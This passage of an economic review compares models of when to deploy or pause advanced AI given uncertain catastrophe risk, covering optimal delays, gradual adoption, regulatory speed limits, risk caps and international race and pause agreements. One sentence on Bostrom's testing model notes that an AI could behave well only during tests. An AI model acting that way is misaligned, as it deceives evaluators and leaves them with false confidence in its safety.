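If the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent, someone with 10 years to live should want deployment within months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait more than a decade. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the best delay, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

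In the bottom row, ordinary medicine doubles average remaining life to 80 years, and the delay at a 20 percent risk rises from 8 months to 6.6 years. Bostrom also considers a larger change, in which people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than 10 years at today's death rates.

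Bostrom models a case in which death rates fall before deployment to the level he expects from AI itself. In the five-year scenario, this lengthens the pause from 1.3 to 6.1 years at a 50 percent risk, and from 3.6 months to 1.3 years at 20 percent. If death rates double instead, because near-AGI systems make the world more dangerous, the pause at a 95 percent risk shrinks from 4.5 to 1.3 years. Several readers complained that he treats the fall in death rates as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. One argued that the paper is really written from the perspective of someone over 60 with cancer and no family.

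He agreed in his reply that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. He said the same of cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, though he thinks it faces strong social resistance. He thinks progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far. If AI short of superintelligence can speed it up, he considers that another reason to make any pause as late as possible.

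The probability of a medical breakthrough that extends life without AI affects the optimal delay about as much as the probability of catastrophe does. In the undiscounted model, at a 20 or 50 percent risk of catastrophe, doubling life expectancy without AI lengthens the delay by about six years, nearly as much as doubling the catastrophe probability does. Bostrom tries seven values of the catastrophe probability but doesn't estimate the chance of a medical breakthrough.

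### Pauses in Jones's model

Tom Houlden's extension of Jones adds an initial pause to the model in which a planner runs AI for some years and then switches it off. Safety research lowers the annual hazard while the AI is running, and waiting means losing growth instead of lives. Consumption grows by 30 percent a year while the AI runs, and by 2 percent a year during the pause and after the AI is switched off.

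Houlden first tests a six-month pause that cuts a 1 percent annual hazard to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most of his cases the pause lowers welfare because it delays growth. It raises welfare only if curvature is relatively low and either the discount rate is low or the hazard falls to 0.9 percent. The largest gain in the value of the future is 3.27 percent, and the losses are around 0.4 percent.

He then lets the planner choose how long to pause, with the hazard falling by about 10 or 20 percent for each year of the pause. In his original results, the planner did not pause in most cases. Pausing was worthwhile only if the hazard fell quickly and either curvature or the discount rate was low. One planner paused for 5 years, which cut the annual hazard from 1 to 0.6 percent, and another paused for 13 years, which cut it to 0.27 percent. A safer AI is also worth running for longer, so part of the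 benefit of a pause is the extra growth afterwards.

Those results date from before Houlden's August 2025 correction, which turned some of the zero pauses positive. A search for the best pause could miss a long one. Suppose curvature is 2, AI brings 10 percent growth, and ordinary growth and the discount rate are both 2 percent. The planner then refuses to run AI if its annual hazard is above 0.62 percent. If the hazard starts at 1 percent and falls by about 10 percent a year, a pause of up to six years changes nothing, because the planner would still refuse to run the AI when the pause ended. A program that tries slightly longer pauses and stops when it finds no improvement will never reach the pauses that are long enough to make the AI worth running. Houlden's own cases have faster growth, so the details may differ. But anyone checking a published recommendation not to pause should try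 pauses of 10 or 20 years as well as pauses of six months.

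## Choosing a pace when the probability is unknown

The models discussed so far assume a single probability of catastrophe. Few planners have one, because published estimates disagree widely. A planner who waits may learn which estimates are closer to the truth. Whether this uncertainty changes the best decision depends on what the planner can still do after learning more.

### When only the average matters

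Suppose a planner must either deploy AI today or refuse it forever, and thinks the one-time risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 or 19 percent. In Jones's baseline, deploying is worth 338.3 years of today's consumption per person if the risk is 1 percent and 276.8 if it is 19 percent. The average is 307.5, the same as for a known risk of 10 percent. Refusing is worth 325, so the planner refuses.

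The planner needs only the average of the risk estimates, because expected welfare falls linearly with a one-time risk. A small weight on a high estimate can therefore change the decision. A planner who is 90 percent sure that the risk is 0.5 percent, but gives a 10 percent chance to an estimate of 95 percent, faces an average risk of about 10 percent and should also refuse to deploy. In Jones's baseline, that planner should deploy only if the weight on the high estimate is below about 5 percent.

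The shortcut of using the average fails for an annual hazard, even if the planner never changes course. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 percent a year. A constant hazard at the average, 1 percent, would give a 33 percent risk over 40 years, but the actual risk is 28.6 percent. Surviving for 40 years is also evidence that the hazard is the lower one. By then the chance that it is 1.9 percent has fallen from 50 to 33 percent, and the expected hazard has fallen from 1 to 0.7 percent a year.

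### Finding out before it is too late

Suppose the first planner waits a year and then learns whether the risk is 1 or 19 percent. The planner then deploys if it is 1 percent and refuses if it is 19 percent. In Jones's baseline this plan is worth 331.3, compared with 325 for refusing at once and 307.5 for deploying at once. Using the 10 percent average in a model that allows only deploying or refusing therefore leads to permanent refusal, even though waiting a year to learn the risk is better.

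Extinction is the extreme case of irreversible harm. A two-period example applies the same reasoning to smaller harms. A technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period. With probability μ, it also does damage of 4 in each period. At the end of the first period, everyone learns whether the technology is harmful. There is no discounting.

If society can drop the technology after bad news, using it in the first period is worthwhile when 1 − 4μ is positive, which means μ is below 25 percent. If society can't drop it, using it from the start is worth 2(1 − 4μ) and waiting for the news is worth 1 − μ, so starting at once is better only if μ is below about 14 percent. At 20 percent, for example, starting at once is worth 0.4 and waiting is worth 0.8.

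Without learning, the planner would start immediately at 20 percent in either case. Waiting is better only if the planner can learn and the harm is irreversible, both at once.

In this version, the best choice for a single technology is all or nothing, but a gradual start is best if some uses are more dangerous than others. Suppose damage ranges evenly from 1 to 5 across the economy's sectors and adoption can't be reversed. At a 20 percent probability of catastrophe, the sectors with damage below 3 should start immediately and the rest should wait, so half the economy adopts the technology. At 50 percent, an eighth of the economy adopts it.

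### Acemoglu and Lensman's gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) builds a full model on this logic. The economy has many sectors, and each can use an old technology or a new one whose quality grows faster. With probability μ, the new technology will turn out to have very harmful uses. If so, the disaster arrives at a random time, at a rate of λ a year. From then on, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's quality, and each can switch back only with probability 1 − η.

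Each year without a disaster makes the planner more optimistic. The odds that a disaster lies ahead shrink at the rate λ:

μ(t)/(1 − μ(t)) = μ(0)/(1 − μ(0)) · e^(−λt)

Acemoglu and Lensman set λ at 5 percent, so a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. A 20 percent belief that one is coming then falls to 8.4 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3.3 percent after 40.

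If the two technologies suit all sectors equally well, the planner uses the new one in a sector with damage d when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη · [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)·Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_O and Q_N are the qualities of the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is this year's gain from using the new technology. On the right, μλη is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and traps the sector, and the bracket is what the sector would then lose forever. Sectors with low damage meet this condition first.

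In the paper's example, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, half the sectors can't switch back, and the discount rate is 4 percent. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. The new one starts out equally good and improves by 2.6 or 3.8 percent a year. With a prior belief of 20 percent, the planner takes about 40 years to adopt the new technology everywhere if it improves by 2.6 percent, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent. The next table applies the rule to the test probabilities, assuming no disaster happens along the way.

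| Prior probability of a disaster | Slower technology (2.6%): first sector adopts | Last sector | Faster technology (3.8%): first sector adopts | Last sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 year | 5 years | 4 months | 10 years |
| 1% | 2 years | 9 years | 8 months | 15 years |
| 5% | 7 years | 24 years | 3 years | 35 years |
| 20% | 18 years | 43 years | 9 years | 59 years |
| 50% | 32 years | 64 years | 17 years | 83 years |
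| 95% | 67 years | 113 years | 37 years | 139 years |

A higher prior delays adoption in every sector but never prevents it permanently, because enough years without a catastrophe eventually reassure any planner. A planner who ignored learning and held the belief at 20 percent forever would never use the slower technology in more than 70 percent of sectors, or the faster one in more than 10 percent. Ignoring learning therefore makes the planner too cautious in the long run, whereas in the two-period example it made the planner start too fast.

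The faster technology reaches its first sector sooner but its last sector much later. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster growth can call for slower adoption. Damage grows with the technology's quality, so a trapped sector loses more. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more relative to the next few years, so a short delay sacrifices little. If the damage is three times a sector's output, the loss from being trapped is 143 times a year's output when the technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and 1,000 times when it grows by 3.8 percent. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, optimal adoption falls to zero.

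That is nearly the opposite of Jones's result, in which faster growth justifies more risk. The difference comes from Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that damage scales with the technology. In sectors where the damage is smaller than the output, they find that faster growth speeds up adoption.

The example's delays are long partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so almost nothing is lost by waiting at first. If it were twice as good from the start, the planner with a 20 percent prior would adopt it immediately in 26 percent of sectors in the slower case, but in only 4 percent in the faster one. The model also needs a discount rate above the growth rate, since welfare is otherwise infinite, so at a 4 percent discount rate it can't be applied to the 10 or 30 percent growth considered by Jones and by Growiec and Prettner.

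The disasters in Acemoglu and Lensman's model are ones that people survive, such as widespread disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks. They set the probability of disaster at 20 percent, doubling a 10 percent survey estimate of existential risk to allow for these lesser harms. Using an extinction probability directly in the model gives a wrong answer, because the model assumes the economy continues after the disaster.

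### Gans and learning by using

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the planner's belief improves at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2025) changes that assumption in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* and reaches a different recommendation.

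In his two-period model, the planner chooses what share of the economy, x, uses AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering it by the second period is x. If nothing bad comes to light, the belief that AI is harmful falls from μ to

μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ]

Without any use, x is zero and the belief stays at μ, so in Gans's own version the planner learns nothing during a pause. To represent Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, he replaces x in this formula with a constant λ, which he calls "lab learning". The planner then learns even during a pause, and this difference in assumptions is why his result differs from theirs.

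The next table shows the share of the economy that should use the technology in the first period of the earlier example, with a benefit of 1 and possible damage of 4 in each period. In the two middle columns, people learn whether the technology is harmful with time, however much it is used. In the last two, the chance of discovering harm equals the share of the economy using the technology.

| Probability of harm | No learning | Time teaches, can go back | Time teaches, can't go back | Use teaches, can go back | Use teaches, can't go back |
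|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | All | All | All | All |
| 20% | All | All | None, then decide | All | Two-thirds |
| 30% | None ever | None, then decide | None, then decide | All | None ever |
| 50% | None ever | None, then decide | None, then decide | None ever | None ever |

In the 30 percent row, a planner who could learn nothing would reject the technology, but one who can go back uses it everywhere to find out whether it is harmful. This planner accepts an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period for a 70 percent chance of a benefit of 1 in the second. Experimenting is no longer worthwhile once the probability of harm reaches 40 percent.

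If adoption is irreversible, using the technology reveals harm but also makes that harm permanent. At a probability of 20 percent, the planner compromises by using it in two-thirds of the economy. At 27 percent, a planner who would reject the technology if there were nothing to learn from using it adopts it in 45 percent of the economy. Above about 29 percent, the experiment is no longer worthwhile. Gans concludes that in the irreversible case, learning makes optimistic planners more cautious and can make pessimistic ones bolder. Some of the cutoff formulas in his 2024 draft don't follow from its own welfare expression, so the table uses that expression directly.

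The right assumption probably depends on the harm. Gans points out that laboratory tests can find a drug's side effects, because the drug behaves much the same outside the laboratory, but they can't easily show how a new social media algorithm will change people's behaviour over years. He also notes that each country's AI policy produces information that other countries can use, which gives each country a reason to let the others experiment.

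His argument is weakest for extinction. Learning by using helps because society can respond after harm appears, which is impossible after extinction. Applying the model to extinction requires assuming that a dangerous AI would first cause smaller, survivable failures and that people would recognise them as warnings. If the first clear sign is the catastrophe itself, wider use adds risk without teaching the planner anything in time to respond.

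A small trial is a possible middle course. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator either release an algorithm at once or first test it in a restricted "sandbox", then release or withdraw it based on the results. They find that taxes on harm alone can't achieve the best outcome, partly because the regulator can't observe what the developers expect.

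### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

A regulator may not know whether it would learn more by waiting or from the technology's use, and the companies building the technology may know things the regulator doesn't. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning. A firm chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back. The technology is either good or bad, and the firm learns at least as much about it as the regulator does. The firm gives more weight to the gains, or less to the harms, than society does.

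Their policy caps the scale of the technology in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. The firm can choose any scale below the cap. They prove that this adaptive cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, meaning that no other rule does better for society under the least favourable combination of what the firm might know and want.

The regulator sets the cap at the path they would choose if they ran the technology themselves with only their own information. Since the firm cares less about harm than society does, it goes slower than the cap only if it has a good reason, such as the chance that bad news is coming, and its caution then benefits society too. If the firm learns good news, the cap stops it from moving faster, and the regulator gives up the gains from doing so in exchange for the guarantee.

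If the number of possible scales is finite, the speed limit is also the only rule among those with this guarantee that the regulator will never want to rewrite later. This matters because a firm that expects the rules to change may speed up or slow down to influence the new ones.

The height of the cap depends on

- the regulator's initial belief that the technology is bad,
- the benefits and harms at each scale,
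- the discount rate, and
- how much the regulator expects to learn from use and from time.

Koh and Sanguanmoo give no numbers, but the two-period example shows how much the last item can matter. With a 20 percent probability of harm and no possibility of reversal, the first-period cap would be zero if society learns from the passage of time and two-thirds of the economy if it learns from use. They also consider a technology that can turn from bad to good while society waits, for instance because of safety research. The cap then also depends on how fast that happens.

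The guarantee doesn't remove the need for a probability of catastrophe. The worst case covers only what the firm knows and wants. The regulator still starts from a belief about the danger, and one who starts from 1 percent will set a very different cap from one who starts from 50 percent. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same authors, reached a similar result for quotas that move with the regulator's beliefs.

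### Testing the system before deploying it

Bostrom's main models assume that the planner knows the risk, but in one part of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* the planner learns about it through tests. The planner starts out thinking that the initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, an average of 50 percent. Once AGI exists, safety work lowers the risk on the same schedule as in his two-phase model, and the planner runs a test each time the work has cut the risk by another fifth. A failure makes the higher risk levels more likely, and a pass makes the lower ones more likely. After each result, the planner decides whether to deploy or keep working.

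The outcome is a policy that responds to evidence instead of a fixed date. In the scenario where AGI arrives in five years and ordinary safety progress is 10 percent a year, the average wait after AGI arrives is 4.7 months if the initial risk was 1 percent, 1.3 years if it was 20 percent, 3.1 years if it was 50 percent and 5.6 years if it was 99 percent. The planner never observes the risk directly, but the waits differ because a more dangerous system fails more tests.

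To measure the effect of testing, Bostrom compares this policy with the best single pause for a planner who has the same spread of beliefs but no tests. Depending on the scenario, testing shortens the average wait by up to 2.1 years or lengthens it by up to 1.9 years. In the scenario where it shortens the wait most, the risk at deployment rises from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, but the planner is still better off because good results allow early deployment in the safer cases. In the scenario where it lengthens the wait most, the risk falls from 20.2 to 17.3 percent.

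The table compares these results with Bostrom's pauses for a planner who knows that the risk is 50 percent. All pauses are in years after AGI arrives.

| AGI arrives in | Ordinary safety progress per year | Known 50% risk | Seven possible risks, no tests | Seven possible risks, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 5% | 1.3 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| 0 years | 10% | 4.1 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 years | 5% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
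| 5 years | 10% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 10 years | 5% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 10 years | 10% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 20 years | 5% | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 20 years | 10% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The third and fourth columns should be identical. Without tests the planner learns nothing, and safety work reduces all seven risks by the same proportion, so only their 50 percent average should matter. But in five of the eight scenarios, the no-test pause is longer than the pause for a known 50 percent risk. The reason isn't clear from the paper. If the known-risk column is correct, testing never shortens the average wait noticeably, and the 2.1-year reduction comes from a baseline that was too long. Bostrom's broader conclusion, that a planner who can test should follow a policy instead of setting a date, doesn't depend on these figures.

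Testing also brings only small gains in his model, between 0.06 and 3.6 percent of expected utility. He attributes this partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive, and says tests are valuable only if decision-makers let the results change what they do. The model also assumes that test results reflect a system's true risk. An AI that behaved well only during tests would give the planner unwarranted confidence.

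### What a pause has to teach

All these models except Gans's assume that waiting produces information. Jones's baseline illustrates how much that assumption matters. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent. The average is 4 percent, below the 4.9 percent cutoff, so without the option to pause the planner would deploy today, which is worth 328.0. A one-year pause that reveals the true risk raises this to 331.3, because the planner can then refuse to deploy if the risk is 7 percent. A one-year pause that reveals nothing and makes AI no safer lowers it to 327.6. The pause is therefore worthwhile if it has at least about a one-in-ten chance of revealing the true risk.

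If the two possibilities are 3 and 5 percent, the average is still 4 percent, but a year's pause isn't worthwhile even if it is certain to reveal the true risk. A risk of 5 percent is so close to the cutoff that mistakenly deploying is only slightly worse than not deploying. The value of a pause for learning depends on how far apart the possible risks are and whether they fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, which the average doesn't show.

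A pause also has to include the work that produces new information. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* distinguishes a pause in which all of a company's computing power serves customers from one in which the computing power freed from capability research goes to safety research. Both stop the frontier for the same number of months, but only the second adds to what people know about making AI safe. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so a planner who enters a rate of learning into one of these models is guessing, much as they are with the probability of catastrophe.

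## Setting a pace when rivals keep going

A single planner who pauses AI development loses only time, but a country or company that pauses alone may also lose its lead, and it can't remove the danger its rivals create. If two countries each run an independent 20 percent risk of causing a global catastrophe, the total risk is 36 percent. If one cuts its risk to 2 percent, the total falls only to 21.6 percent.

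The winner of a race may gain power at everyone else's expense, but a catastrophe would kill people in every country. A government that considers only its own citizens' welfare will therefore accept more risk to win than a planner who considers everyone's.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines these problems in two papers from 2026. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the rival appears only as a limit on how long the leader can delay. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the rival does its own research and also copies the leader's.

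### A cap on danger and a limit on delay

Both limits in the first paper come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation published in August 2026. One option is to cap each company's risk, for example at 1 percent a month. The group thinks that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

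Gan follows one developer through the AI Futures Project's takeoff, which lasts 18 months at full speed, as capability F rises from 0 to 1. The developer's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, half of it goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The monthly hazard is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ] · e^(−S)

Here h is the state risk of operating a model, k is the step risk of each advance, Ḟ is the speed of progress and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of every later model.

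The scenario starts from the group's 75 percent risk at full speed. Gan caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent a month each. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to meet the cap.

If the developer puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months, so meeting the cap takes at least 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months, made up of the 18-month takeoff and the 12 months of delay that the rival's catch-up time allows. Since 17.2 is 57 percent of 30, no rule can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes. (The two 57s are a coincidence.)

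Gan chose the assumed productivity so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, the AI Futures Project's figure for a regime of capped risk. Treating that regime as a pause is Gan's own assumption. The scenario also assumes diminishing returns, so putting 20 times the usual share of computing power into safety makes people learn only 2.7 times as fast.

The policy that Gan studies most closely starts with 12 months in which all computing power goes to safety research. The developer then repeats its full-speed path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it at first, and the rest can go to safety. This policy keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Gan does not know whether any policy can keep them if it is between 57 and 69 percent as productive.

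At that 69 percent limit, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. The loss is that small only because computing power grows so fast that most of the five-year value comes after month 30. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the same policy leaves a 2 percent risk. Under that assumption, a version with 7.5 months of safety research at the start would leave an 8 percent risk, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value.

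The monthly cap does much less on its own. A hazard held at the cap for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent risk, slightly more than the 75 percent at full speed. In Gan's simulation, a developer who slows down just enough to stay under the cap uses the whole 12 months of delay but only lowers the risk to 64.5 percent. If safety research is half as productive and the full-speed risk is still 75 percent, that developer needs 25 months and the risk rises to about 82 percent. A regulator who wants a low total risk therefore needs to limit the total or specify when the safety work happens.

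### How the required time shrinks with the probability

The 17.2 months depend on the 75 percent starting point. In Gan's equations the hazard is proportional to −ln(1 − P), where P is the risk at full speed, so the least possible time for safety work is

months = ln[57 · ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − 0.75)] / 0.236

where 0.236 is the safety knowledge gained per month with all computing power. The next table applies this formula to the test probabilities, with the cap held at 0.0492 a month. Its last column gives the pause a developer needs if all computing power goes to safety during the pause and the usual 5 percent does afterwards.

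| Risk at full speed | Final hazard compared with the cap | Least time for safety work | Pause needed before normal development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.2 times | None | None |
| 1% | 0.4 times | None | None |
| 5% | 2.1 times | 3.2 months | None |
| 20% | 9 times | 9.4 months | 5.8 months |
| 50% | 29 times | 14.2 months | 10.6 months |
| 75% | 57 times | 17.2 months | 13.5 months |
| 95% | 124 times | 20.5 months | 16.8 months |

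The safety work in the third column can overlap with development, so it isn't a delay. At a 5 percent risk, the safety research the developer does anyway during an 18-month takeoff is enough to meet the cap. At 20 percent, the developer has to pause for about half a year. A 12-month pause is long enough for risks up to about 62 percent. Above that, the developer also has to do more safety research than usual after the pause.

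The pause shortens slowly as the assumed probability of catastrophe falls, because each halving of the starting hazard shortens it by only 2.9 months. Lowering the probability from 95 to 50 percent shortens the pause by 6.2 months, and lowering it from 50 to 20 percent shortens it by another 4.8.

All of this assumes the regulator keeps the same cap when the estimated risk is lower. Gan instead lowers the cap in proportion to the hazard, to 0.0102 a month if the full-speed risk is 25 percent and 0.0018 if it is 5 percent. The final hazard is then always 57 times the cap, and the safety work takes 17.2 months at every probability. A regulator with that rule would delay AI just as long for a 5 percent risk as for a 75 percent risk. A fixed cap is more consistent with the earlier models, whose cutoffs for acceptable risk don't fall when the estimated risk does.

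### How long a leader can pause alone

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower starts six months behind the leader and never slows down. About 81 percent of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas spreading, and the rest from its own research. When the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, so the follower slows as it gets closer. If u is the ratio of copied progress to own progress when the leader stops, and both stay simple enough to treat own research as constant, then

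catch-up time / current lead = (1 + u) · ln(1 + u) / u

With u at 3.9, a leader with a six-month lead can pause for 12 months before the follower catches up. If better security halved the rate at which the leader's ideas spread, it could pause for 15.2 months, and the risk of catastrophe after the longest possible pause would fall from 29 to 18 percent.

A rival also changes which rules work. The next table compares the risk from one developer with the worldwide risk when a follower keeps racing. Compute floors reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research. The floor on safety research alone takes computing power from customers and causes no delay.

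| Rule | One developer, 75% risk at full speed | Follower keeps racing, 80% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| One-year pause, research computing goes to safety | 20% | 29% |
| Compute floors | 16% | 41% |
| 25% of computing power for safety, taken from customers | 46% | 57% |
| One-year pause, research computing goes to customers | 63% | 71% |
| AI research may use only older models | 68% | 87% |
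| Monthly hazard cap | 65% | 97% |

The floors leave 7.7 percent of computing power for capability research in the first column and 5 percent in the second, but the columns differ too much in the last two rows for that to matter. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff, when its models are already dangerous, which gives the follower time to reach the same level. A cap on American companies that makes sense without a rival could therefore raise the risk for everyone.

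Moving computing power from customers to safety research cuts the worldwide risk from 80 to 57 percent without giving up any of the lead. This is probably the easiest rule for a government to defend if it doubts its rivals will stop, though it reduces risk less than a pause would.

### Pausing together

If both countries stop capability research and continue safety research, neither falls behind. In Gan's baseline, the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent if both race and 29 percent under the best pause by the leader alone. A 12-month mutual pause lowers it only to 27 percent, but a 24-month pause lowers it to 6.7 percent and a 36-month pause to 2.3 percent. The main benefit of the agreement is that the pause can last longer.

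The next table extends these results to other probabilities. The two countries' paths don't depend on how dangerous AI is, so the cumulative hazard under each policy is proportional to the hazard at full speed. This is consistent with Gan's figure of a 28 percent risk from a race when the full-speed risk is 25 percent.

| One developer's risk at full speed | Both race | Leader pauses alone for 12 months | Both pause for 24 months | Both pause for 36 months |
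|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 5.8% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 23% | 5.4% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 55% | 16% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| 75% | 80% | 29% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| 95% | 97% | 52% | 14% | 4.9% |

Lengthening the mutual pause from 24 to 36 months lowers the risk of catastrophe by 4.4 percentage points if the full-speed risk is 75 percent, but by only 0.7 points if it is 20 percent. If it is 5 percent, the third year lowers the risk by less than 0.2 points, and Jones's baseline planner would value that reduction about as much as the growth lost by waiting.

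The effect of a pause also depends on the length of the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed instead of 18, with the same 75 percent risk, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the risk to 26 percent, a 36-month one to 10 percent, and the best one-sided pause to 49 percent. Most of the 10 percent risk that remains after the 36-month pause comes from the follower, because Gan assumes its safety research goes half as fast as the leader's. If an agreement also required the follower to match the leader's safety research, a 36-month pause would lower the risk to 1.5 percent.

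Gan also assumes that the first country to finish the takeoff ends the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI defensively. Without that assumption, the follower keeps creating risk until it finishes too. The risk is then 79 percent instead of 6.7 percent after a 24-month mutual pause, and 94 percent after the one-sided pause. The low figures for mutual pauses therefore depend on an assumption that the model doesn't justify and that is at least as important as the 75 percent.

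### Whether the agreement would last

The low risks after a mutual pause also require both countries to comply until the end. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can catch up faster the longer the pause has lasted. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7.

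To prevent cheating, the countries pay for monitoring that might discover a secret program in time. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats without being caught. Monitoring deters cheating if the expected number of discoveries per month is at least

ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w

where w is the time, in months, that the other country has to respond. Neither country will pay for more than 0.056 discoveries a month, because the monitoring would then cost more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. So w has to be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that at month 18.9, before a 24-month pause would end.

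Matched safety research extends the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring keeps it going through month 31.8. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and there would be no agreement at the baseline monitoring cost. The payoffs are invented, so these dates are only examples. The shrinking time to respond is a more general problem because it follows from the growth of computing power.

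The assumed probability of catastrophe affects the agreement in two opposite ways. When Gan replaces the invented risks with those from the takeoff scenario, racing at the start carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than restart after catching the follower cheating, so the follower has no reason to fear being caught. After 6.1 months of safety research, racing becomes safe enough to make the leader's threat to restart believable. The agreement holds only from then until month 10.4.

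With a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the threat to restart is believable from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth less to both countries. The agreement lasts only 0.1 months at the baseline cost of monitoring and 5.3 months at half that cost. In this game, a higher estimate of the danger makes countries more willing to pay for an agreement but less willing to enforce it by restarting.

### When fear of catastrophe stops a race

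A race may also stop without inspections if the competitors think it is dangerous enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a growing hazard of disaster. When the risk of disaster, the speed of safety progress and the firms' current earnings are all low, the only equilibrium is a race. When they are high, the firms hold back to keep pace with safety. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

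A one-shot example with the stakes from Gan's game shows how the probability of catastrophe can produce these three outcomes. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control of advanced AI is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally if both race or both pause. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Suppose a mutual pause is safe, and the probability of catastrophe is p if at least one country races.

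If the other country pauses, pausing is worth 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 and advancing alone is worth 5(1 − p) − 0.8, so advancing is better if p is below 28 percent. If the other country advances, advancing is worth 3(1 − p) − 0.8 and pausing is worth (1 − p) − 0.2, so advancing is better if p is below 70 percent.

Both countries therefore race when the assumed probability of catastrophe is 0.5, 1, 5 or 20 percent. At 20 percent, each ends up with 1.6 instead of the 2.8 it would get if both paused. At 50 percent, each does what it expects the other to do. At 95 percent, both pause. The example ignores the benefits of getting AI sooner, which would make racing more attractive.

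At 50 percent, the outcome depends on trust, which secrecy damages. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms have a harder time holding back when they can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them. This is a reason to make companies disclose their internal models, even if nobody's estimate of the risk changes.

The competitors' own risk estimates are the ones that matter here. A published survey median of 10 percent doesn't change their decisions if company executives or heads of government think the risk is 1 percent. In this example, a country that thinks the risk is 80 percent would hold back even if its rival thought it was 5 percent, leaving the less worried country to race ahead.

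Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that firms can keep racing even when they expect winning to leave them worse off. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to build AGI first, while spending on safety makes AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but delays it. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends a larger share on speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous.

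Firms expect to gain from building AGI only below a critical market size, but they still race above it, where the expected value of AGI is negative. This is plausibly because a competitor will probably build AGI anyway, so a firm that drops out still faces the danger. Raising a firm's estimate of the risk may therefore do little to slow it in a crowded market unless it also expects its competitors to slow down.

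Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the critical size also determines whether it makes the resulting AGI more or less dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances. In their model the risk of catastrophe results from the firms' choices, so a user can't enter a published probability and read off how fast the firms will go.

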